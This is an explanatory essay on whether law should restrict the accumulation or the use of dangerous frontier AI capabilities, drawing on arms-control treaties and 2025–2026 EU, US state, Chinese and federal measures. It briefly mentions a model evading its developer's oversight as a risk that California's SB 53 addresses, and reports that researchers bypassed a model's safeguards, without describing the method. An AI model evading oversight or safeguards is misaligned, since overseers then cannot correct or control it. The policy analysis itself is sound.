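# Regulating the stockpiling or the deployment of dangerous AI capabilities

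## What it means to control accumulation or use

Law can restrain a dangerous capability by limiting its accumulation or its use. A limit on accumulation stops people from building the capability up and keeping it, while a limit on use lets them keep it but restricts what they do with it. Arms control, in which states agree to restrain their own weapons, has tried both. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poison gas in war but let states keep stockpiles, and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 also banned making and storing it. Lawmakers now face a similar choice over frontier AI models, the general-purpose systems that are among the most capable of their time. A company that has finished training such a model can keep it unused, run it for its own purposes, offer it to a few customers or open it to the public, and a rule can apply at any of those points.

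### The life of a weapon

A chemical weapon such as a poison gas artillery shell begins when chemists find a toxic compound (research). Engineers work out how to put it into a shell and test the result (development), a factory makes shells in quantity (production), and the army stores them (stockpiling). The government may sell some to an ally (transfer). In a crisis, the army moves guns and shells to the front and holds them ready (fielding). Then a gunner fires one (use). Accumulation covers the steps from research through stockpiling. Fielding is hard to class as either accumulation or use, because a shell beside a gun hasn't hurt anyone yet but could within minutes.

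*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022), a study for the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), sorts arms-control measures by where they fall in this sequence. Nonproliferation agreements are meant to prevent access to the underlying technology. Bans like the one on land mines leave the technology available but prohibit developing, making or storing the weapon. Arms-limitation treaties permit production but cap how many weapons a state may have in peacetime, as the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 did for warships. Other agreements restrict or forbid use in war. The table gives one agreement for each stage, though several cover more than one stage.

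| Stage | Agreement | What it restrains |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1970) | Access to the technology behind nuclear weapons |
| Development | Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963) | Nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water |
| Production | Convention on Cluster Munitions (2008) | Making cluster bombs (also storing, transferring and using them) |
| Stockpiling | Mine Ban Treaty (1997) | Keeping antipersonnel mines (also making, transferring and using them) |
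| Transfer | Missile Technology Control Regime (1987, not legally binding) | Exports that could help build nuclear-capable missiles |
| Fielding | Seabed Treaty (1971) | Placing nuclear weapons on the seabed |
| Use | Protocol on blinding lasers (1995) | Using lasers designed to blind people permanently |

The research row is the loosest fit, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets every member have nuclear power for peaceful purposes and so hardly amounts to a ban on nuclear science. The treaty could also go in the transfer row, since the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* describes the wider nuclear regime as a mix of treaties, monitoring bodies and export controls. Older agreements did even less to restrict science. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre review the treaties that European powers signed between 1868 and 1936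 on bullets, gas, aircraft, submarines and warships, and find that none tried to stop the spread of chemistry or the internal combustion engine. The treaties restricted what militaries could build, or how they could fight with it.

Rules can apply to a single weapon at several stages. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), a report on how AI developers could make claims that outsiders can check, lists limits on the proliferation, quantity and deployment of nuclear weapons among the successes of arms control. People who work on AI use "deployment" to mean something else.

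### Two meanings of "deployment"

In arms control, to deploy a weapon is to put it in place ready for use. New START, the treaty that capped American and Russian long-range nuclear forces from 2011 until it expired in February 2026, shows how exact the term can get. Each side could have 1,550 deployed warheads. A State Department fact sheet, the Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation's *Deployed and Non-Deployed Launchers* (2010), gives the rule for launchers: a silo or submarine tube normally counts as deployed only if it actually contains a missile. When an American submarine went into a long overhaul, the crew took the missiles out. The missiles became "non-deployed" and dropped out of the count of 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The empty tubes became non-deployed too, but still counted towards a separate ceiling of 800 launchers and bombers. (The predecessor treaty,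 START, had produced odder results. Under its rules an empty silo went on counting as deployed after the missile programme it served had shut down.)

These limits largely excluded what was in storage. New START did not track or limit warheads once a side had taken them off their launchers, as the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) cites expert estimates that each country has roughly 4,000 warheads, of which about 1,700 are on strategic delivery systems. That leaves some 2,300 on each side that the cap on deployed warheads did not cover. (The estimate of 1,700 is higher than the cap of 1,550 probably in part because the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead, whatever it could carry.) The negotiators knew about this gap and set the ceiling of 800, which included empty launchers, to make it harder for either side to "break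 out" by quickly loading spare launchers. The usual measure of that danger is breakout time, the time a party needs to turn what it lawfully holds into a usable weapon.

Deploying a missile was also a distinct event with a date. The two governments notified each other whenever they moved a nuclear weapon, and NPR's *For the first time in decades* (2026) reports more than 25,000 notifications over the treaty's fifteen years.

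In AI, to deploy a system is to make it available to users. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an evidence survey with advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, uses "pre-deployment" testing for the tests a company runs before it releases a model. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) distinguishes internal deployment, which makes a system available only inside the organisation that built it, from external deployment, which makes it available to customers or the public. Under this scheme, development is the phase when a tool exists but nobody has put it to work. These definitions affect what statutes require. California's law on frontier models, SB 53, requires a developer to publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new model, and the law firm DLA Piper (2025) lists managing catastrophic risk from internal use under a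 separate duty.

New START counts a missile in its silo as deployed. By that logic, a model that runs all day on its developer's own servers is deployed too, even if no customer has ever seen it, and it may be further along than the missile. Someone who uses "deployed" loosely to mean "released" would call the same model undeployed. "Fielding" is therefore a safer word for readiness, and writing about AI should specify "internal" or "external" deployment.

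### The same sequence for a frontier model

A frontier model begins with training, a long computation in which the developer adjusts billions of numbers until the model performs well. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in that computation, and regulators can measure it before anyone knows what the model can do. Keep the Future Human, an online policy proposal, would set a hard cap on training compute, which would control accumulation at the earliest practical point.

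When training ends, the developer holds the model weights, the file of learned numbers that makes up the model. Internal deployment usually comes next. Frontier companies use their newest models in-house for weeks or months before a possible release, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026). Its example is Claude Mythos Preview. An early version was available inside the AI company Anthropic from 24 February 2026, 42 days before the company announced the model on 7 April.

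The next stage is limited release to chosen partners or vetted customers, followed perhaps by general release. Misuse, which means applying the model to a harmful task, is last on the list, but it can happen at any point after training because employees and thieves can use the model before it is released.

The comparison with the gas shell is imperfect in places. Training combines research, development and production, because a developer who finishes it has a working model and can copy it without a factory. Transfer also covers two quite different acts, both of which count as "general release". If a company offers its model through a website, customers send requests and receive answers, but the weights stay on the company's machines and the company can cut a customer off. Only publishing the weights resembles handing over the shell, because anyone can then download the model and nobody can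 recall it.

Governments led the development of nuclear weapons, whereas private companies are driving AI and competing for the lead. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) takes this contrast from Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison. A treaty binds the states that join it, so a rule on holding model weights would still have to be applied to companies, presumably through domestic law.

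### What would count as an AI stockpile

A stockpile is a capability that someone holds ready but has not released. For AI, at least three kinds of thing could fit this definition.

A limit on accumulation would most obviously apply to the weights of unreleased models. Weights do nothing until they are run, however, so the limit could also cover the computers that run them. New START's drafters capped empty launchers because a stored missile poses much less of a threat without one, and the same is true of weights without enough computers. But the same computers may serve paying customers one day and run the unreleased model the next, and no outward feature marks them as part of an arsenal.

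An organization can also stockpile what a model has already produced. The clearest case is a collection of undisclosed software flaws, which the software's makers do not know about and so have not fixed. An intruder can use one to break in. A company or agency that has used a capable model to search widely used programs for flaws may end up with a long list of them, and the list stays useful even if somebody deletes the model the next day. The list becomes less useful over time as software makers find and fix flaws on their own, much as some munitions deteriorate in storage.

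### Three differences from shells in a depot

Counting nuclear weapons makes sense largely because they are physical objects that take heavy infrastructure to produce and maintain. Model weights are so easy to copy that a cap on the number of copies would mean little. A thief can also take the weights while leaving the original in place. Destruction is less reassuring too, because a deleted model may survive in other copies, whereas a destroyed weapon is gone. States have removed or destroyed over 53 million antipersonnel mines since the Mine Ban Treaty, by Scharre and Lamberth's figures. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), the web edition of the same study, adds that a state could update its software after inspectors left far more easily than it could build more missiles.

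A single model also combines harmful and useful abilities. Several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards, according to the *International AI Safety Report*, because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The companies did not remove the models' knowledge of biology. Much of what helps a novice make a pathogen also helps a student pass an exam, and safeguards of this kind mostly govern what the model will do for a given user. AI differs from physical materials only in degree here, since many of those are also dual-use, which means that they serve both harmful and beneficial purposes. The Non-Proliferation Treaty exists in its present form because reactors and bombs draw on the same science. But a gas shell has no valuable peaceful use, while a rule against holding a frontier model would also prevent its use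 for tutoring and programming.

An AI model kept in-house is usually in use there, whereas an artillery shell can sit in a depot unused. This is probably the difference that matters most when choosing whether to regulate accumulation or use. AI developers build models in order to run them, and an unreleased one may be writing code or helping with research on its successor. Some of these in-house versions have fewer restraints than the public ones. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* describes "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request and which frontier companies often use for research and development. A law that regulates only external deployment therefore leaves a good deal of use unregulated, as well as the stockpile.

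### One model, taken through the sequence

Suppose a company trains a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in computer code that an intruder could exploit. Engineers can use the same skill to find and repair those flaws. What would a rule on accumulation forbid, and what would a rule on use forbid?

A rule at the training stage would forbid the training run, most likely by capping compute. Ferret would never exist, so any repairs it might have made possible would be lost too. However, a smaller model with narrower training might stay under the cap and find flaws nearly as well.

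A rule on holding the weights would let the company train Ferret and learn what it can do, but then require the company to delete the weights. A milder version would let the company keep the weights if it met a security standard for guarding them.

If the rule applied to internal deployment, the company could keep Ferret stored on disk and perhaps run safety tests on it. Its engineers could not use the model for anything else, including work on the company's own code. That would be a heavy restriction, because checking the company's own code is about the most defensible use of the model.

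A rule on limited release would let the company use Ferret in-house but forbid sharing it with outsiders, or with outsiders who had not passed some check. A browser maker could then not get access to Ferret to look for security flaws in its browser. A rule on general release would allow that access but stop the company from offering Ferret to the public or publishing its weights. A rule on misuse would permit all of this and forbid only the break-in, which is already a crime in most countries.

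Suppose the law regulates only general release and misuse. The company runs Ferret in-house for six weeks and collects 400 flaws in other firms' software, without telling those firms. It has complied with both rules because it hasn't released Ferret or broken into any systems. If the government then passed a law against holding the weights, the company could comply by deleting Ferret and still have the list of flaws. To cover the list, the law would need a rule about the flaws themselves, such as a duty to report each one to the software's maker within a fixed number of days.

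## Where AI law now draws the line

Most real AI laws start to apply at about the point of release, like the imagined one that left Ferret's owner alone. As of early December 2026, none of the regimes below outright bans a company from training a frontier model or keeping its weights, and the heaviest duties begin when the company offers the model to someone else. Several laws also require the company to report on what it does with a model before then. Only these earlier duties apply to a capability the company is holding back, and they vary considerably between laws.

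### The European Union

The EU's AI Act regulates frontier systems as "general-purpose AI models". Since 2 August 2025, it has imposed duties on the "provider" of such a model, meaning the company that develops it and places it on the market. Article 3 defines placing on the market as first supplying a model in the EU for distribution or use in the course of business, whether paid or free. This includes models that customers use through a website and models whose weights anyone may download.

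Every provider must keep technical documentation and have a copyright policy. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model is presumed to pose such risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Compute is only a rough measure of capability, so the European Commission can also designate models below that threshold. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), lists four duties for models with systemic risk: evaluating the model, assessing and reducing its risks, reporting serious incidents, and cybersecurity.

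The duty to notify can start earlier. Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after a model meets the 10^25 threshold or the provider learns that it will. Developers reserve computers for large training runs well in advance, so the notice can be due while the model is still in training. The Commission then knows that the model exists, but the notice gives nobody a right to halt the run.

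The Act is much less clear about a model that no customer ever sees. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market. Recital 97, part of the explanatory preamble, exempts a model that its developer uses only for internal processes, as long as those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. Under the same recital, however, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. A recital helps courts interpret a law but creates no duties, and the binding definition of a provider still depends on placing a model on the market. There is therefore a respectable case both for and against applying the Act to a large in-house model.

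In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Joe Kwon and Stephen Casper of MIT point to Article 3(11) as another provision that might cover such a model, because it defines "putting into service" to include a developer's "own use". But the definition covers AI systems, while the frontier duties apply to models, so it probably helps the Commission less than it first seems to.

The Code of Practice, which companies can sign voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act, goes further than the Act's wording. Signatories promise to assess and reduce systemic risks along the "entire model lifecycle" and to have a safety and security framework in place before they put a model on the market. However, Kwon and Casper note that the detailed report on a model, including its evaluation results, is due only when the company puts that model on the market. For a model that stays in-house, the Commission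 mainly receives the framework, a high-level description of the company's procedures. The company also sets its own risk tiers and decides which to accept.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself, and it can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under Article 93 it can also call on a provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it, and a provider that refuses risks a fine. This is the strongest standing power over frontier models in any of these statutes, but all three measures concern supply to the market, so the Commission would have nothing to withdraw in Ferret's case.

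### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers a company once it starts to train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. Most of the duties apply to "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. The statute defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so the duty to publish a transparency report begins at release. But Kwon and Casper read SB 53 and its New York counterpart as the most explicit attempts so far to address internal use.

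A large developer in California must publish a framework that describes how it handles catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. It must review its risk assessments before it releases a model or decides to "use it extensively internally". It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of its assessments of internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company proposes. If there is a serious incident, the incident report must state whether it involved internal use.

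The framework must also cover the security of unreleased weights, which is the closest SB 53 comes to regulating a stockpile. This requirement is weaker than the security rule imagined for Ferret's weights because each company writes its own standard.

Nobody in California can order a company to stop, but the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for a company with revenue in the billions. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. CSIS finds that none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York contains a similar provision.

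New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has changed a lot on the way. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited the release of a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final text dropped that prohibition and follows California's law closely, down to the same undefined word "extensively". It differs mainly in how the state finds out about things:

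- A large developer must file a disclosure statement with an office in the Department of Financial Services before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York, and must renew it every two years. California has no register.
- It has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, against 15 days in California. Both states allow only 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.
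- California protects employees who report dangers, and New York's final text doesn't.

The Act also covers only models that somebody develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York.

Illinois's SB 315 had just been approved when CSIS completed its comparison in June 2026. It resembles the California and New York laws but requires an outside audit, a requirement that legislators in both those states had included in their bills and removed before passage. An auditor could check what a company has told the state, which neither of the other two laws provides for. The value of audits for in-house models will depend on whether auditors get to see them.

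It is hard to say how many companies the American thresholds cover. In May 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that three models were above 10^26 FLOP (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and about fifteen more were above the EU's threshold of 10^25. CSIS cites these estimates and concludes that California's law would in practice cover only xAI and OpenAI. That count is probably too low, because outsiders have to estimate the compute of models whose developers publish no figures, while the legal duty depends on the actual figure, which the developer knows.

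### China

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China. They do not cover an organisation that develops or uses generative AI without offering it to the public, however capable its model. Under Article 17, the provider of a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the government before launch. Regulators can order a provider that breaks the rules to suspend its service.

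The assessment deals largely with political content. But Hogue-Spears argues that Beijing could add tests of cyber ability to the existing filing without a new legal theory (*China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built*, an opinion piece in the trade publication Compliance Week). A company that prepares can complete the process quickly. Baidu opened its chatbot 16 days after the measures took effect. By April 2025, 346 services had filed.

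The Chinese government now appears to be interested in models before they are released. In July 2026, Hogue-Spears reports, the Ministry of Commerce met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restricting foreign access to their most advanced models, including unreleased ones. Such a rule would control transfers abroad, but the companies could still build and run the models in China.

### Washington's interventions in June 2026

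Until spring 2026, the Trump administration mostly worked to prevent regulation of AI developers. CSIS dates the administration's growing concern to the restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in April, which reportedly found thousands of software flaws on its own. In June, the government acted three times, each time by a different legal route.

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. It directs agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of cyber ability. Developers can request this decision while a model is still in development. Under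 Section 3(c), the framework cannot be read as authorizing mandatory licensing of a model's development or release. The order relies on criminal law to address misuse, and directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

The order also sets up a clearinghouse in which agencies and companies find and verify software flaws and arrange for repairs. Joining is voluntary, so Ferret's owner could still keep the list of 400 flaws to itself.

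The Commerce Department went much further ten days later. On 9 June Anthropic had launched two versions of the same underlying model, Claude Fable 5 for the general public and Claude Mythos 5 with some of the safeguards lifted. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), a directive on 12 June barred all foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company couldn't check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

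According to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic objected that the technique had turned up only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. It also said that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute.

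As written, the directive controlled access by nationality. It did not require Anthropic to delete the weights or stop training a successor, and American staff could keep running both models. But it did restrict internal deployment for foreign staff, which none of the state laws does.

The legal basis for the Anthropic directive was an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The Commerce Department has sent many such letters about chip sales to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. The letter cited a rule on military-intelligence users in a short list of countries, but applied the restriction to foreigners from every country.

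Export law treats the "release" of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that using a chatbot amounts to a release. The customer sends a prompt and gets an answer back, and never sees the weights or the source code. Commerce itself has classed cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department could reply that a rival who collects enough answers can train a copy of the model on them, a technique called distillation, so that access gives away the technology in the end. But people can also reconstruct source code from finished software, with a lot of effort, and the rules still exclude finished software from this kind of export. (A lawsuit of 23 June attacked the directive on similar grounds and added a claim about the free flow of information.)

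Model weights probably count as technology, so the directive's legal basis was strongest for Anthropic employees who handle the weights directly and weakest for the public, whose access it cut off. A Biden administration rule would have explicitly put model weights on the export-control list, but Commerce rescinded it in May 2025.

The government lifted the restrictions in stages. A letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) removed the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fable stayed restricted until Commerce ended the directive on 30 June, after 18 days. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the directive and had not needed to, S&P Global (2026)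 reported. A single department had taken a product offline worldwide by letter, without publishing criteria that other companies could try to meet.

The White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 at first to a small group of government-approved partners. The framework from the executive order did not exist yet, according to Gold's CNN report, *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*. OpenAI agreed, and the limited release began on 26 June. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer". In public, he said that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea but that he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers", as TechCentral reported from Reuters. A White House official denied that any permission was needed. General release followed on 9 July.

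OpenAI had no legal duty to wait those 13 days, but it had just watched Commerce shut down a competitor's models, which may explain why it agreed to a request.

### The September accord and the bills in Congress

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on advanced AI. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to "self-police" AI development* (2026), described it as a form of self-regulation. The signatories promised to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Such commitments concern how a company runs itself, so they could cover in-house models as easily as released ones. They have no legal force, and a company that ignored them would face embarrassment at most.

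Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by 2 December 2026 (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Kwon and Casper examined one federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. It would require developers of advanced systems to give the Department of Energy their code, training data and weights on request, and would forbid them to deploy a system if they refused. The bill defines "deploy" as releasing a system outside the developer's custody, so a company that never released its model would lose nothing by refusing.

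Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House on 23 July 2026. It covers developers that train models above 10^26 operations. The original text would have barred states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reports. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a new version that would let stricter state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new version would also add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. Recursive self-improvement happens inside the company, so internal use would directly trigger these duties. Trahan has not released the full text, and Obernolte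 has not yet agreed to the changes. Democrats won both houses in November, but a bill would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

The United States limits Chinese companies' accumulation of AI capabilities but has no comparable limit on its own companies. It does so by restricting Chinese access to chips, which a developer needs in large numbers to train a frontier model or run one at scale. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to close a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in data centres abroad.

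### Three gaps around internal systems

Kwon and Casper read the EU, California and New York texts and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill in January 2026, and found the same three weaknesses in how each deals with internal systems. They relied on the wording of the texts, which shows that a company could avoid oversight by keeping a model in-house, but not that any company has done so. Since then Illinois has legislated, the Commission has gained its powers and Washington has acted, so the findings may be partly out of date.

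It is often unclear whether AI laws cover internal use. When a company uses a model to write code for the model's successor, that use is both research and company work, so a research exemption may or may not cover it. California and New York avoid this problem by naming internal use in their laws, but neither defines how much use is "extensive". The measure could be hours of running time, the number of staff who rely on the model, or something else.

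Later measures have improved on this, but mostly on paper. The executive order classifies models, including those still under development, by what they can do in a test, whether or not the company calls its work research. But the order doesn't bind developers. The revised FRONTIER Act, which is still a draft, would name one kind of internal use. The June directive did apply inside a company, but on the basis of employees' nationality, which has little to do with how dangerous a model is.

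AI laws are mostly written for a finished product that somebody can assess once and review occasionally. An in-house model has no launch date and may change every day. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that passes an assessment in January, then is retrained daily throughout February while engineers connect it to new tools. By March it may be much more capable, yet the company can describe each change as too small to report. The EU's Code comes closest to addressing this, because new tools or extra computing power are supposed to prompt another review, but the provider judges whether the changes have "materially undermined" its earlier safety case.

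Nothing since January has really changed this. Outside audits, in Illinois or under the accord, still cover only a single point in time, and the executive order offers the government a single window before a model's first outside release. The company may have been using the model internally for weeks by then, as happened with Mythos Preview.

**Information.** When a company sells a model, users and rival firms soon discover what it can do. They have no such evidence about a model kept in-house. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill has a circular problem, because officials could demand documents only from a company they already knew was covered. Officials could learn from New York's register which companies to ask, but not which models those companies are running. Regulators in California and New York receive summaries and cannot check them against the underlying tests. Kwon and Casper contrast this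 with nuclear power, where the American regulator keeps inspectors on site with access to live monitoring data.

The later laws help most here. Compulsory audits in Illinois let someone other than the company check its claims. The European Commission can now demand documents and run its own evaluations. The notice under Article 52, which Kwon and Casper don't discuss, should tell it about large models early. That works well when a company plans to sell the model in Europe, but a company that plans to keep the model in-house permanently can argue that it isn't a provider.

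Kwon and Casper suggest basing a company's duties on what its system does, for instance whether the company relies on the system's work or gives it access to sensitive infrastructure. A simpler alternative is to apply the duties once a company uses more than a set amount of computing to run a model. Regulators could check such a threshold more easily, but it would cover some harmless work and miss some dangerous work. Duties based on function would fit the risk better, but they would depend on companies reporting honestly about systems that nobody else can see.

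### The regimes compared

| Regime | What triggers a duty | Main duty | Who can stop the activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Supply in the EU; for the notice, reaching or expecting to reach 10^25 FLOP | Evaluate the model, reduce risks, report incidents, secure the model | The Commission can seek a restriction, withdrawal or recall from the market; its power over purely internal use is doubtful |
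| California SB 53 | Training above 10^26 FLOP; release; "extensive" internal use | Framework, transparency report, regular summaries on internal use | Nobody; the attorney general can seek penalties |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | As in California, plus registration before development | As in California, with faster incident reports | Nobody; the state can seek penalties |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developing a covered frontier model | Framework, incident reports, compulsory outside audit | Nobody; the law has no shutdown provision |
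| China's Interim Measures | Offering a service to the public | Security assessment and algorithm filing before opening | Regulators can block or suspend the service, but not internal use |
| US Executive Order 14409 | Planned release to trusted partners | None; developers may offer up to 30 days' early access | Nobody |
| US export directive (12–30 June 2026) | Access by any foreign national, including staff | Obtain a licence first | The Commerce Department, by refusing a licence |
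| US request on GPT-5.6 (June 2026) | Planned general release | None in law; OpenAI agreed to limit its first customers | Nobody formally |
| White House accord (September 2026) | Signing | Internal controls, outside auditor, board committee; not legally binding | Nobody |
| FRONTIER Act, revised (not yet law) | Training above 10^26 operations; recursive self-improvement | Disclosure, audits, incident reports | Unsettled until the full text appears |

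## The case for regulating use

Supporters of regulating use think the law should restrict what people do with a dangerous capability but mostly leave them free to build and keep it. Unlike the laws just described, many would also leave release unregulated, since publishing a model doesn't in itself harm anyone. International law has long treated weapons in roughly this way.

### What states may hold by default

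In the 1980s the United States armed rebels against the government of Nicaragua and mined Nicaraguan ports. It justified this partly by claiming that Nicaragua's military build-up was excessive and proved aggressive intent. The International Court of Justice dismissed this point as irrelevant in *Military and Paramilitary Activities* (1986), usually called *Nicaragua v. United States*. It held that international law does not limit how heavily a state may arm itself, except where the state has accepted limits by treaty or otherwise. The UN Charter, by contrast, forbids attacks on other states whatever the weapon, except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authority.

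The UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. It did not ask about possession, but some governments argued that possession is itself an illegal threat. The Court did not accept this as a general rule in *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996). It reasoned that having the weapons may suggest a state is prepared to use them, but that a threat is illegal only if the use the state has in mind would be illegal. The judges split seven to seven on the question of use, and the president's casting vote carried a finding that using nuclear weapons would generally break the laws of war. The finding left open whether a state could lawfully use them if its survival were at stake.

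An opponent can object that a default only applies until governments agree on something better. States have agreed to give up biological and chemical weapons, and the same judges found unanimously that governments have a duty to negotiate nuclear disarmament. The default also protects sovereign states, not AI companies. Parliaments forbid people to keep explosives without a licence, whether or not they consent.

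Supporters can accept all this and still put the burden of proof on whoever wants the limit. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that a measure needs a stronger justification if it acts on anticipated harm, burdens people who did not cause the harm, or bypasses ordinary lawmaking. The June directive against Anthropic arguably did all three.

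### Holding weapons to prevent their use

A government that practices deterrence keeps a weapon so that its enemies expect retaliation and decide not to attack. If this works, possession prevents use, and a ban on possession would first remove protection from the countries that obey it. But the International Court of Justice noted that the intention to use the weapon must be credible, so a deterrent has to be close to usable.

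The Court declined to rule on deterrence itself. Governments that defended deterrence said that nobody had used nuclear weapons since 1945 only because the circumstances that might justify using them had fortunately not arisen. Their opponents argued that fifty years of non-use was evidence that a customary rule against use had formed. The judges found states too divided on the question to conclude that such a rule existed.

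A no-first-use pledge is a rule on use alone. A government promises not to be the first to use nuclear weapons and remains free to own as many as it likes. China has made this promise, and repeated it when it ratified a protocol to the treaty that bans nuclear weapons from Latin America. In 1995 all five recognised nuclear powers promised not to use theirs against non-nuclear members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. (All except China made an exception for a country that attacked them or their allies together with a nuclear-armed state.)

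Such promises need no inspectors and no agreement on how to count warheads. But a government can drop one overnight, and outsiders cannot verify that it means to keep its word. Supporters can reply that a pledge still affects how armed forces prepare, because a country that plans only to retaliate can keep its missiles at lower readiness.

Deterrence applies only partly to AI, because retaliation requires a known culprit and victims of cyberattacks often don't know who attacked them. The defensive argument for holding the capability applies better. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) write that the best counter to a sophisticated AI is a better AI.

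### Harm depends on context

Whether a capability causes harm often depends on information that isn't available to the model. Narayanan and Kapoor made this argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a Knight First Amendment Institute essay that treats AI as a general-purpose technology that spreads gradually and that people can keep under control.

Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of phishing, in which a criminal uses a fake email to get an employee's password. The attacker scans social media for personal details, picks a target, asks a model to write a persuasive message, and then uses the stolen login. None of these tasks is malicious in itself. A marketing department also wants persuasive emails, and the model can't tell the two requests apart, because the plan that connects the steps is in the attacker's software. A model strict enough to refuse the criminal would also refuse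 the marketing department. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore put the main defences at later stages of the attack, in email filters, browsers that block malicious sites, and staff training.

American law has made a similar distinction before. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose original version would have made it a crime to distribute bomb-making information online. Kapoor and Narayanan note that the version that eventually passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime through their instructions.

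One objection is that the company running the model has information that the model lacks, such as customer accounts and suspicious patterns across thousands of requests. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that monitoring customers is already a control on use and leaves the company free to have the model, but that reply works only while the weights stay with the company.

### General models have no safe half

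Nuclear technology has a fairly clear line between civilian and weapons uses. A power station can run without bomb-grade uranium, so a government can supply reactors to another country on condition that it doesn't enrich fuel itself. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, find no such line in AI. Dodge and Hochberg imagine a single model that writes a legal brief, a phishing campaign and a protein design on the same day, and an inspector would find the same file each time.

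Klyman and Piliero conclude that governments should concentrate on norms of behaviour. Under the Incidents at Sea Agreement, the American and Soviet navies kept their ships but accepted limits on how close they could operate to each other, and the rules remained relevant when the ships changed. In 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi pledged not to steal intellectual property by hacking, although both countries kept the ability to do so. Their other precedent, the Outer Space Treaty, is less apt because its ban on positioning nuclear weapons in space limits fielding rather than use.

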